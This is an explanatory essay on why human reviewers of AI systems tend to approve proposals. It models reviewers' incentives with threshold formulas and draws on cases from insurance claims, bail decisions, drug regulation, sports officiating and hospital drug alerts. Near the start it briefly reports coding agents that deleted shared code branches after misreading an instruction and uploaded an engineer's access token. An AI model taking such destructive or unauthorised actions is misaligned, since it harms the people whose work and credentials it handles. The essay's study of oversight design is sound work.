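# Why human reviewers of AI tend to approve, and how to design review that corrects it

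## What reviewers of AI are asked to do, and why approving is the easier answer

In human review of AI, a person called the reviewer approves or refuses an action or decision that an AI system proposes before it takes effect. The point where the process stops to wait for the reviewer's answer is called the review gate. Companies use human review for matters as small as a single computer command and as large as a product launch, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems.

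Reviewers make their smallest decisions when they supervise coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work instead of only suggesting it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default waits for the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Most of these requests are harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own log, including an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In content moderation, software flags a post as breaking a platform's rules, and a moderator confirms or rejects the flag. On a software team, an agent may write a whole change to a program, which a developer must read before it joins the code that everyone else uses. And when a company has finished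 training a new AI model, a person or committee has to agree to its release. That proposal usually comes from the team that built the model, but the reviewer is in much the same position, because colleagues are waiting and can go ahead only if the reviewer approves.

Approving a proposal means letting it stand. A reviewer can err by approving a proposal that should have been refused (a wrong approval) or by refusing one that should have been approved (a wrong denial). The consequences of each error depend on the gate.

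| Review gate | Proposal | Wrong approval | Wrong denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Run a command | The command destroys a colleague's work | The agent sits idle over a harmless command |
| Moderation queue | Remove a flagged post | A legitimate post disappears | A post that breaks the rules stays up |
| AI-written code change | Add the change to the shared program | A fault enters the program | Sound code waits for a rewrite it did not need |
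| Model release | Offer the model to the public | A model with a dangerous flaw goes out | A safe model stays in the laboratory |
| Insurance claim | Refuse to pay | A patient pays for care that the plan covers | The insurer pays for care it did not owe |

### When approving the software means refusing a patient

In the insurance row, the reviewer who approves the software's decision is refusing a patient's claim. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, built a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for a given illness. If the claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for refusal, and a doctor on Cigna's staff, called a medical director, signs the refusal.

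In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal company documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said a batch of fifty took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second per claim. Neither figure measures time spent reading, since former employees said the doctors signed in batches and saw no patient records. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals add up to 100 hours of work for the entire medical staff. One medical director turned down 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would take about 40 hours at the same rate.

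Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. The 1.2 seconds remains an allegation in the lawsuit that followed, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeats it only as part of the complaint. The court also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and described it as a process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments. But the judge rejected Cigna's reading of its own plan terms. Under that reading, software could decide what was medically necessary "so long as a medical director pushes the button", a phrase quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna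 a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna was still fighting the case in late September 2026, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

A public programme now has a similar review step. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people, has used private vendors with AI tools to assess requests for certain treatments in six states, and a clinician must review every denial. The vendors earn money from the spending they prevent. A low quality score cuts a vendor's payment by only 5 to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the government.

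### The argument in three premises

Doctors reviewing PxDx cases for Cigna had good reason to agree with the software. Signing took a moment, while disagreeing meant opening a file, and every month the medical directors received a scorecard of how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. The harm of a wrong denial fell on a patient they didn't know, typically as a bill of a few hundred dollars, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed over a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

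Generalised, the argument runs as follows:

1. A refusal has costs that are immediate, visible and attached to the reviewer.
2. The harm of a wrong approval comes late, or falls thinly on many people, or leads nobody back to the reviewer.
3. Reviewers respond to the costs that they themselves bear.

It follows that reviewers will approve some bad proposals that they would have refused if they had stood to suffer the harm themselves. The argument does not imply that reviewers approve everything or assume that they are lazy or dishonest. But all three premises are empirical, and any of them may be false at a particular gate.

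Accepting a recommendation is not the easier answer where rejecting it is as quick and as welcome. Cigna has in effect argued that this is true of its other reviews, in which a nurse recommends that a doctor refuse payment and the doctor can reject that recommendation by approving the claim. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) quotes the company as saying that it would be far quicker for its doctors to approve every claim, since a denial needs a deeper look at the records, a letter and perhaps a telephone call. But a former medical director told Rucker and Armstrong that denying was faster, because the nurse had already written the text. A log of minutes per case, split by the doctor's answer, would show which is faster.

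The premise that harm surfaces late and goes untraced could be tested by sampling bad proposals that reviewers approved and checking how many were discovered, how soon, and whether anyone traced them to the approver. If most were discovered and traced within a year, the premise fails. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) give a general reason to expect it to hold. They argue that the failures that matter most in deployed AI look plausible, arise across several components and people, and build up over time. Theirs is a perspective paper without new data, so it gives only a reason to investigate. The premise seems weakest for coding agents. A programmer who lets an agent delete her own branch may well discover it the same afternoon and know that she approved it, though a leaked access token could go unnoticed for much longer.

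The premise about reviewers' response fails if their decisions stay put when the costs change, so that they catch no more bad proposals after refusing has become cheaper or wrong approvals dearer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives the premise a formal version. A person receives AI advice and either accepts it or works out the answer alone. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right, *h* the person's own chance, *e* the cost of the effort, and *s* the difference to that person between a right answer and a wrong one. Someone who trusts the AI and weighs these things rationally accepts its advice whenever

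*a* > *h* − *e*/*s*

The last term causes the problem. Suppose a reviewer would be right 95% of the time, thinking a case through costs her the equivalent of $2, and being right is worth $20 more to her than being wrong. She does best to accept any AI that is right more than 85% of the time, even if it is less accurate than she is. If only a quarter of outcomes are traced back to her, the $20 shrinks to $5 on average, and the threshold falls to 55%. Untraced harm therefore makes her more likely to approve, just as extra effort would.

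By the same reasoning, we should expect too many refusals rather than too many approvals where a wrong approval would reach a named person within days and nobody would ever notice a wrong denial.

### Other reasons why people approve

Reviewers also approve bad proposals for reasons that have little to do with their incentives. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among several biases that hamper oversight, along with anchoring, which makes people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. This influence can fade. The same work cites Stevenson's 2018 study of judges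 in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

Habituation occurs when repeated prompts, nearly always harmless, dull a reviewer's attention. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" and reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a filter that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In the second case, the reviewer is tired and primed to click by the three-hundredth routine approval, and a malicious action gets through. The paper models this fatigue but does not measure it in people. Still, when a programmer approves actions on her own computer, habituation is probably a better explanation than untraced harm, because she will often suffer the consequences herself.

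Some reviewers cannot tell a bad proposal from a good one. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, conclude in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. Someone who cannot see what the system is doing, for example, will not know when to pause it. Mitchell and colleagues describe similar problems among experienced developers, who assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct because it passes its automated tests. They also warn that using such agents for a long time weakens the skills that reviewers need.

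Lack of authority is the remaining cause, and it is easily confused with a bad incentive. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth whose algorithm predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. Its case managers, some of them licensed therapists, could see that certain patients needed longer, but they could only recommend more days, and a physician made the final decision. They also had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's prediction in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Former case managers said they could be disciplined for missing the target. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to deny care or gives staff an incentive to do so. If the former employees are right, case managers lacked the authority to approve more care and also risked discipline for recommending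 it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the two problems when it defines a reviewer's authority as being able to override without harming her career. It is better to treat them separately, since an organisation can give reviewers written authority to refuse and still punish them for using it.

### A case with only the incentive at fault

Debby Day is much closer to a pure example than the PxDx doctors, who lacked information as well as time. A physician at Cigna for nearly fifteen years, she had full power to approve or reject requests for payment, and she reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. No machine made the recommendations, so automation bias was not a factor. Nor did she lack knowledge or attention. According to Rucker and Armstrong, she noticed that one file named the mother as the patient when a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation.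 In another, the nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip.

Such care took time, but Cigna's monthly dashboard listed four minutes for a prior authorisation request, which the company called an average and Day understood as a limit. In October 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a productivity score of at least 70%, slightly below the median for its medical directors, and warned that she could lose her job. More than 70 doctors could see a spreadsheet that tracked speed, but reviewers had nowhere to look up errors. Day said that she and others had asked how often patients overturned their decisions on appeal, and that nobody would tell them.

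Day did not give in, and eventually retired. Her case shows that the pressure existed, but the evidence that it worked comes from her colleagues' behaviour. She and another former medical director said that pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on was common enough to have a name, "click and close". Fatigue may have contributed. Cigna said that it did not know the term and would not tolerate the behaviour, called Day a disgruntled former employee, and denied that pay depended on speed. But her manager had written in a 2019 email that case volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

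### Why the cause matters for the remedy

An organisation that mistakes one cause for another will choose the wrong remedy. Training that includes cases where the AI is known to be wrong may help with automation bias and supply some missing knowledge, but it does not change the incentive. A course on the typical errors of nurses or algorithms would have taught Day little, and her managers only offered help in working faster. Conversely, rewarding reviewers for every bad proposal they catch achieves nothing if they cannot recognise one, and a reviewer who is tired by the three-hundredth prompt needs fewer prompts.

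An organization can narrow down the causes fairly easily by having reviewers rejudge some of their own past approvals, with no time limit and nothing at stake. The batch mixes approvals that turned out badly with sound ones, so that reviewers can't guess which are which. Reviewers who now refuse the bad ones knew enough to refuse them the first time, which points to incentives or fatigue. Comparing their errors early and late in an ordinary shift helps to separate those two. Reviewers who approve the bad ones again either can't judge them or trust the AI too much, and having them judge another batch without seeing its recommendations will usually show which. Lack of authority can be checked without an experiment, by looking at what happened to the proposals that reviewers refused.

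## Working out what each answer costs the reviewer

Anyone who sets up a review gate can work out the reviewer's incentives before the first proposal arrives. The work begins with a list of everything that approving and refusing may cost, who bears each cost, when it falls, and how likely somebody is to link it to the reviewer. For a developer who reviews code changes that an AI agent has written for a colleague, the list might look like this:

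| Cost | Who bears it | When | Does it come back to the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a faulty change: the service breaks | Customers, and the staff who repair it | Weeks or months later | Only if someone finds the change that caused it and looks up who approved it |
| Refusing any change: explaining, arguing, reading a second version | The reviewer | The same day | Always |
| Refusing a sound change: a feature comes out late | Customers and the colleague | Within days | Usually, because the colleague complains |

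Denial friction also includes any reward the reviewer loses by refusing. For example, if she earns a bonus for every case she closes, and a refusal keeps the case open, she loses the bonus by refusing.

Past cases give rough figures for most entries. For traceability, the organisation can take last year's known failures and work out the share in which investigators named the approver. That share will be too high, because it leaves out failures that nobody discovered. For denial friction, the organisation can time a few refusals, from the reviewer's answer to the last message about it.

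### Two thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is bad, given what the reviewer knows. A wrong approval does harm *H* and a wrong denial does harm *D*, whoever suffers them. On average, then, approving costs *pH* and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*D*. The organisation should refuse when the first is larger than the second, which means when

*p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*)

The reviewer makes the same comparison with her own costs. Let *a* now stand for her penalty for a wrong approval (in the earlier formula it was the AI's accuracy), multiplied by the traceability and by a discount for the time before the penalty arrives. Denial friction, *f*, falls on her whenever she refuses, rightly or wrongly. If the refusal turns out to be wrong, she also bears some added blame, *d*, again reduced by the chance that nobody notices. Approving costs her *pa* on average, and refusing costs her *f* + (1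 − *p*)*d*. She therefore refuses only when

*p* > (*f* + *d*)/(*a* + *d*)

This is her approval threshold. Neither *H* nor *D* appears in it, so a reviewer whose personal costs are the same for a payroll system and a canteen menu would apply the same threshold to both. Any unit works, as long as it is the same throughout each formula.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose a wrong approval does 1,000 units of harm and a wrong denial does 20. The organisation should then refuse any proposal with more than about a 2% chance of being bad (20/1,020). The reviewer's penalty for a wrong approval is 100, but only one wrong approval in ten is traced to her, and the delay reduces the penalty's weight to 0.8, so *a* is 8. With friction of 2 and added blame of 3, she refuses only when the chance that a proposal is bad exceeds 5/11, or about 45%.

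If a proposal has a 20% chance of being bad, approving it costs the organisation 200 on average and refusing it costs 16. But approving it costs the reviewer 1.6 and refusing it costs her 4.4, so she approves it.

| What changes | *a* | *f* | *d* | Reviewer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 3 | 45% |
| Friction disappears | 8 | 0 | 3 | 27% |
| Half of wrong approvals lead back to her | 40 | 2 | 3 | 12% |
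| Half lead back to her and friction disappears | 40 | 0 | 3 | 7% |
| All wrong approvals lead back to her | 80 | 2 | 3 | 6% |
| Only 2% lead back to her | 1.6 | 2 | 3 | She approves everything |

In the last row, friction exceeds the expected penalty, so her best choice is to approve even a proposal she knows is bad. At the other end of the table, where tracing is perfect, her threshold is still three times the organisation's, because she bears the friction and the penalty is small compared with the harm.

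An organisation can also make refusing too easy. If the reviewer faced no friction and no blame for wrong denials, with *f* and *d* both at zero, her threshold would be zero and she would refuse anything that raised the slightest doubt. Without friction, the two thresholds are equal when *a*/*d* equals *H*/*D*, which is 50 in this example. An organisation that has removed friction therefore still needs some blame for wrong denials, though far less than for wrong approvals.

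The gap does damage only when *p* is between 2% and 45%, because the reviewer and the organisation agree about all other proposals. If nearly every bad proposal is either obvious or impossible to recognise, few proposals fall in that range, and changing the reviewer's incentives will change few of her answers. The formula also takes *p* as given, although she chooses how hard to look before settling on it.

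### How a machine's recommendation changes the blame

Reviewers may be blamed less for the same mistake when they followed a machine, which lowers *a*. The best evidence comes from a bail reform in Kentucky that Stevenson also studied. After an arrest there, a judge decides by telephone, in a few minutes, whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. A simple scoring tool already rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law left the scores unchanged but recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate.

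*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the boundary, even though it gave no new information to judges who already knew the rating. The raw increase for low- and moderate-risk cases was about 50%, but some of that came from judges who had previously ignored the ratings. The effort of departing from the recommendation is an unlikely explanation, because a judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk". Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge looks mistaken if a released defendant reoffends, while nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. When the law recommends release, part of the blame moves to the people who wrote the recommendation. The figures fit this explanation, but they would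 also fit if judges were simply doing what the legislature wanted.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest the same. In one that Penn State describes, people were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for a missed diagnosis if she had agreed with the AI than if she had disagreed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes another, with more than 1,300 participants, which suggested that radiologists look more culpable for missing something if an AI had found it. The cases were hypothetical, and real courts may decide otherwise. But a radiologist who expects such judgments has a reason to agree with the AI even when she doubts it. In the worked example, if sharing the blame with a machine reduces *a* from 8 to 4, the reviewer's threshold rises from 45% to 71%.

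### Drug regulators face the opposite incentive

If the model is right, we should expect reviewers to refuse too often where wrong approvals are conspicuous and wrong denials are not. Drug regulators are the classic case. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a harmful drug for sale, the victims can be identified and the agency's approval is on record. Patients also die of their disease when the agency withholds a useful drug, but their families rarely learn that a treatment was awaiting approval.

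If a regulator faced the same friction and added blame as in the worked example, but every harmful approval came to light at once, *a* would be the full 100 and her threshold would fall to about 5%. The right threshold would be 50% if withholding a good drug did as much harm as approving a bad one. Real friction may be even lower, because drug companies are reluctant to antagonise the agency and usually supply whatever further data it asks for, according to the Cato Institute (2016), a think tank that favours less regulation. The institute also calls wrong denials the more "career-friendly" error.

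The best-known numbers for this argument come from the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1973 published a study of a 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs worked. According to a summary in Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he estimated that the law halved the number of new drugs without reducing the share that were ineffective, and that preventable sickness and death cost a net $300–400 million a year. New drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year after 1965, according to figures the Cato Institute published in 1985. The opinion piece *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* makes the same case today. It cites a calculation for pancreatic cancer that weighs the two errors by their harm and puts the acceptable risk of passing an ineffective drug at 24 to 28%, compared with the usual 2.5%.

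McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on Peltzman's analysis in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, studies of this kind met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy experts. The 1962 evidence is weak evidence about officials' incentives because the law itself raised the standard of proof, so approvals would probably have fallen even if officials had no reputation to protect.

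Comparing the FDA with its outside advisers is a better test, since the advisers see much of the same evidence and have less to lose. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. The FDA usually follows its advisers. In 81% of the disagreements from meetings between 2010 and 2015, the advisers supported a product and the agency did not approve it. Another study, of 376 meetings, also found the agency more cautious. But research on 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 found that the agency approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended, particularly after they had voted against approval. The agency also chooses which drugs to send to an advisory committee. The share of newly approved drugs that went to one fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, so the later comparisons cover an unusual selection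 of drugs.

The evidence for excess caution is thinner than the argument's fame suggests. Forrest and colleagues found only fifteen empirical studies of how factors other than clinical evidence influence FDA approvals, and more than half came from two research programmes. Ten of the fifteen mainly measured how fast the agency decided, not how well.

The more telling evidence shows the agency changing its behaviour when the consequences it faces change. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that drugs moved through review faster when the patients' organisations were wealthy and the disease received media coverage. In such cases, a withheld drug does have visible victims. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* generally accuses the agency of too much caution, but it describes AIDS patients as a rare exception because they were organised and vocal enough to make officials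 face some criticism for withholding drugs. In 2016, amid strong patient advocacy, a senior FDA official approved a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, overruling her own scientific reviewers and going against the advisers' vote.

Deadlines seem to have a similar effect, because a reviewer who holds out for more evidence risks missing one. Since the early 1990s, companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency has worked to deadlines. The trade magazine MM+M reported that 14% of 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. Carpenter, who led the study behind these figures, told the Harvard News Office (2008) that many approvals came "right up against the deadline". Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA was preparing a rebuttal.

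The deadline figures also have an innocent explanation, which is that drugs with doubtful evidence take longer to judge, so more of them would reach the deadline anyway. A later safety problem doesn't always mean the approval was wrong, either. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* recounts an argument by Carpenter and Ting that even a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the regulator made a mistake, if nobody could have detected the harm during the review. Any estimate of *a* from past failures at an AI gate should likewise allow for problems that nobody could have detected during review.

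The public harm from a wrong denial is easy to underestimate. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, points out that people who can't get an approved drug turn to other treatments, which may be unsafe and are outside the FDA's control. The harm from those treatments belongs in *D*. Similarly, employees who tire of refusals at an AI gate may take their work to an unsupervised tool.

### Which error people notice

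Asking who would complain about each mistake helps predict which way a reviewer will err. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004) gives the example of a shop assistant who gives the wrong change. Customers point out the error when they receive too little, and the paper assumes that they keep quiet when they receive too much. A manager who relies on complaints therefore hears only about the customers who received too little. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows that, to avoid complaints, officials give in to demands they should refuse.

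At many AI gates, a colleague wants the proposal to go through and will complain if the reviewer refuses it. The people harmed by a wrong approval may not know there was a review. With drugs, a wrong approval is more likely to draw complaints than a wrong refusal, unless patients organise. Cigna's patients had every reason to complain about a wrongly approved denial, but the company expected few to appeal.

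Besides complaints, *a* and *d* also depend on what happens after someone notices a mistake. In professional tennis, from 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call, and the verdict of Hawk-Eye, a system of linked cameras, appeared on a screen in front of the crowd. Correcting a ball wrongly called in normally settled the point. But when a ball was wrongly called out, play had already stopped, so the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which could lead to another dispute.

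In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) found from 698 matches that officials began to call more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls equally close on the inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Challenges corrected 34% of the mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of the mistaken "out" calls, so judging by traceability alone, we would expect officials to call more balls out. They instead moved towards the error that was more likely to be exposed, apparently because exposure was less unpleasant for that error.

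The tennis comparison is not a randomised experiment. When Almog and colleagues kept only tournaments with matches from both periods, the shift shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. But officials' behaviour within matches supports their interpretation. After a public correction, officials leaned away from the kind of error they had just made, and more strongly if they had wrongly stopped play.

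Baseball umpires react similarly. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players appeal calls to an automated system, which overturned 54% of the calls they contested. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that after a call was overturned, umpires adjusted their calls near the edge of the strike zone where they had erred, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. Over the season, the umpires' boundary moved towards the machine's by more than earlier trends would explain, while their consistency mostly followed its existing trend. In the terms used here, their threshold changed more clearly than their ability to tell a ball from a strike. For an AI gate, this suggests that one embarrassing incident will not keep reviewers careful for long.

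### Conscience and professional pride

The formula so far treats reviewers as selfish, but many would be ashamed to approve something dangerous even if nobody ever found out. The formula can account for this. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* adds the client's welfare to the official's own payoff, weighted by *v*, how much the official cares about the client. Here, a reviewer who cares about everyone affected adds *vH* to *a* and *vD* to *d*, and neither amount depends on traceability.

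Even a little concern for others lowers the reviewer's threshold a lot. If the reviewer in the worked example gives harm to others one hundredth of the weight she gives her own costs, and all the numbers are in the same unit, her threshold drops from 45% to 25%. With a weight of one tenth, it drops to 6%, and as *v* grows it approaches the organisation's 2%. Debby Day, the Cigna doctor who kept reading files closely, presumably had a high *v*.

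But conscience can also make a reviewer favour one side. A reviewer who thinks mainly of the colleague waiting for an answer adds to *d* but not to *a*. If her sympathy adds 5 units, her threshold rises to 63%. The 2004 paper concludes that organisations should sometimes prefer officials who care less about the people whose cases they decide, especially where those people will reliably protest against mistakes that hurt them. By that reasoning, a gate where developers contest every refusal may be safer with a reviewer who has little sympathy for them.

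A reviewer whose professional pride lies in being right dislikes both errors equally, so her pride adds the same amount to *a* and *d*. In the example, 20 units of this pride move the threshold from 45% to 49%, slightly further from where the organisation wants it. Pride in never letting a bad proposal through would add to *a* alone and lower the threshold. Pride in being right may still help by making her look harder, and some loan officers do keep screening borrowers when their pay rises with every loan.

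## Measuring whether too much is being approved

A reviewer's incentives are a reason to suspect that she approves too much, but only measurement can show whether she does. Most organisations look first at the approval rate because their systems already record it. It rarely settles the question, because the right rate depends on how many prompts are dangerous. If a tenth of Claude Code's prompts were dangerous, users who accept 93% of all prompts would let through at least three in ten of the dangerous ones. If only one in ten thousand were dangerous, nearly every refusal would be a mistake.

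### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose two reviewers each receive 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad, and each approves 97% and refuses the other 300. Reviewer A's refusals include 90 of the bad proposals, while Reviewer B's include 5, barely more than the 3 expected from refusing 300 at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad proposals refused (catch rate) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
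| Good proposals refused | 210 of 9,900 (2.1%) | 295 of 9,900 (3.0%) |
| Wrong approvals expected in a sample of 500 approvals | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Correct refusals expected in a sample of 100 refusals | 30 | 1.7 |
| Catches expected among 100 planted errors | 90 | 5 |

With the illustrative harms used earlier (1,000 units for a wrong approval and 20 for a wrong denial), A's mistakes cause 14,200 units of harm and B's cause 100,900. Approving everything would cause 100,000, so the organisation would do slightly better with no review than with B.

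Only a very high or very low approval rate can prove whether a reviewer approved bad proposals. If either reviewer had approved more than 99%, she would have approved some bad proposals, because only 99% were good. At 97%, her 300 refusals could include all of the bad proposals or none of them.

Re-judging 500 random approvals from each reviewer distinguishes A from B less reliably than the averages suggest. About 59% of such samples from A would contain no wrong approvals, so finding none is weak evidence about whether her catch rate is 90% or 99%. If the judges also wrongly reject 1% of sound approvals, they add about five false findings to each sample. The expected totals then become 5.5 for A and 9.9 for B, a gap that chance could easily close.

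Estimating the catch rate requires a sample of refusals and a sample of approvals, each scaled up to the full set it came from. Refusals take less work to check, because a competent reviewer's refusals contain most of the bad proposals. But if only refusals were checked, a reviewer who refused just the ten most glaring of 100 bad proposals would look perfect. For B, two correct refusals in a sample of 100 imply about six among all 300, and five wrong approvals in a sample of 500 imply 97 among all 9,700. Her estimated catch rate is then 6 out of 103, or about 6%.

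Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. With 100 of them, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points either way, so nobody could confuse A with B. Even 20 would separate these two, though the margin for a middling reviewer would be about 22 points. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend putting synthetic failures, known-bad outputs and replays of near misses into the approval stream. Somebody has to remove the planted errors before they take effect, and they must be about as hard to spot as real ones. They also test only for kinds of fault that the organisation already knows about. (Planted errors can serve as a basis for pay as well, which raises separate problems.)

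In one experiment, researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They submitted 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, as the medical reference service epocrates reports, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

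Reviewers' confidence can't replace a test of whether they catch defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on several tasks. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success in finding defects varied considerably. They tested the code and looked through its results, but not in a way that would have revealed a hidden defect. Minutes per case and approvals per hour can indicate that a reviewer is overloaded, but a reviewer who takes more time may still miss defects by looking in the wrong place.

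### Poor judgment or a high threshold

A low catch rate can mean that the reviewer can't tell bad proposals from good ones, or that she can tell but demands too much evidence before refusing. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, separates the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) to AI systems that check other systems' recommendations. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The criterion, *c*, marks where the overseer draws the line between them. With *z* as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve,

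*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(share of good proposals refused)

Reviewer A's *d′* is 3.3 and Reviewer B's is 0.2. If the bell-curve assumption holds, B could catch 90 bad proposals by refusing more, but she would also refuse about 85% of the good ones, so making refusal easier for her would help little.

Suppose Reviewer C has A's sensitivity but catches only half of the bad proposals. She would refuse 50 bad proposals and about 5 good ones, for an approval rate of 99.5%. If she lowered her threshold to A's, she would catch 40 more bad proposals and wrongly deny about 205 more good ones. Using the harm values above, that would prevent 40,000 units of harm and add 4,100. C therefore approves too much in the sense that the incentive argument predicts. B's result is harder to interpret, because a reviewer with no reason to look closely will also have a low *d′*. Having B rejudge old cases without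 time pressure, as described earlier, would show whether she could do better.

### Hospital drug warnings

Hospitals have produced the fullest evidence on how far counting clicks differs from measuring judgment. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of allergies, excessive doses or dangerous combinations. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, an allergy warning halts the order until the doctor accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason from a list. The software warns the doctor if the drug exactly matches a recorded allergy or if it only belongs to the same class or a related group, so a recorded allergy to morphine triggers a warning for codeine.

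A doctor overriding a software warning is rejecting the software's advice, while a reviewer approving an AI's work is accepting it. Both choices are tempting for the same reason, which is that one click lets the work continue, and both raise the question of how many of those clicks were right.

Doctors override most warnings. A systematic review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. Two rates from 2023 are above that range. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that 98% of 850,672 medication warnings were overridden that year. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy warnings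 in Birmingham in the same year, of which doctors overrode 98.9%.

The 99% override rate in Birmingham could mean that the warnings were useless or that doctors had stopped reading them. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, often after staff had recorded the allergy, so many warnings were probably false alarms. But doctors overrode 98.5% of the warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. Some told the researchers that they expect the warnings and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them.

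### What experts found when they read the files

Researchers have had pharmacists and doctors read patients' records and use written criteria to judge whether each override was appropriate. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

The studies near the bottom of that range are as careful as those near the top. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings that a drug or dose was unsuitable for a patient with weak kidneys. Judges found only 85 of 289 overrides appropriate. Doctors who overrode most often did only slightly worse than the others, so a doctor's override rate was a poor measure of the quality of their decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about dangerous drug combinations in primary care clinics that had already screened out many unimportant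 warnings. About a third of the overrides were wrong, and the most common risk among those was a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Two sets of warnings are at the other end. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) covers warnings about high doses in intensive care. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) covers a mixture of warnings in the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital.

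| Warnings | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
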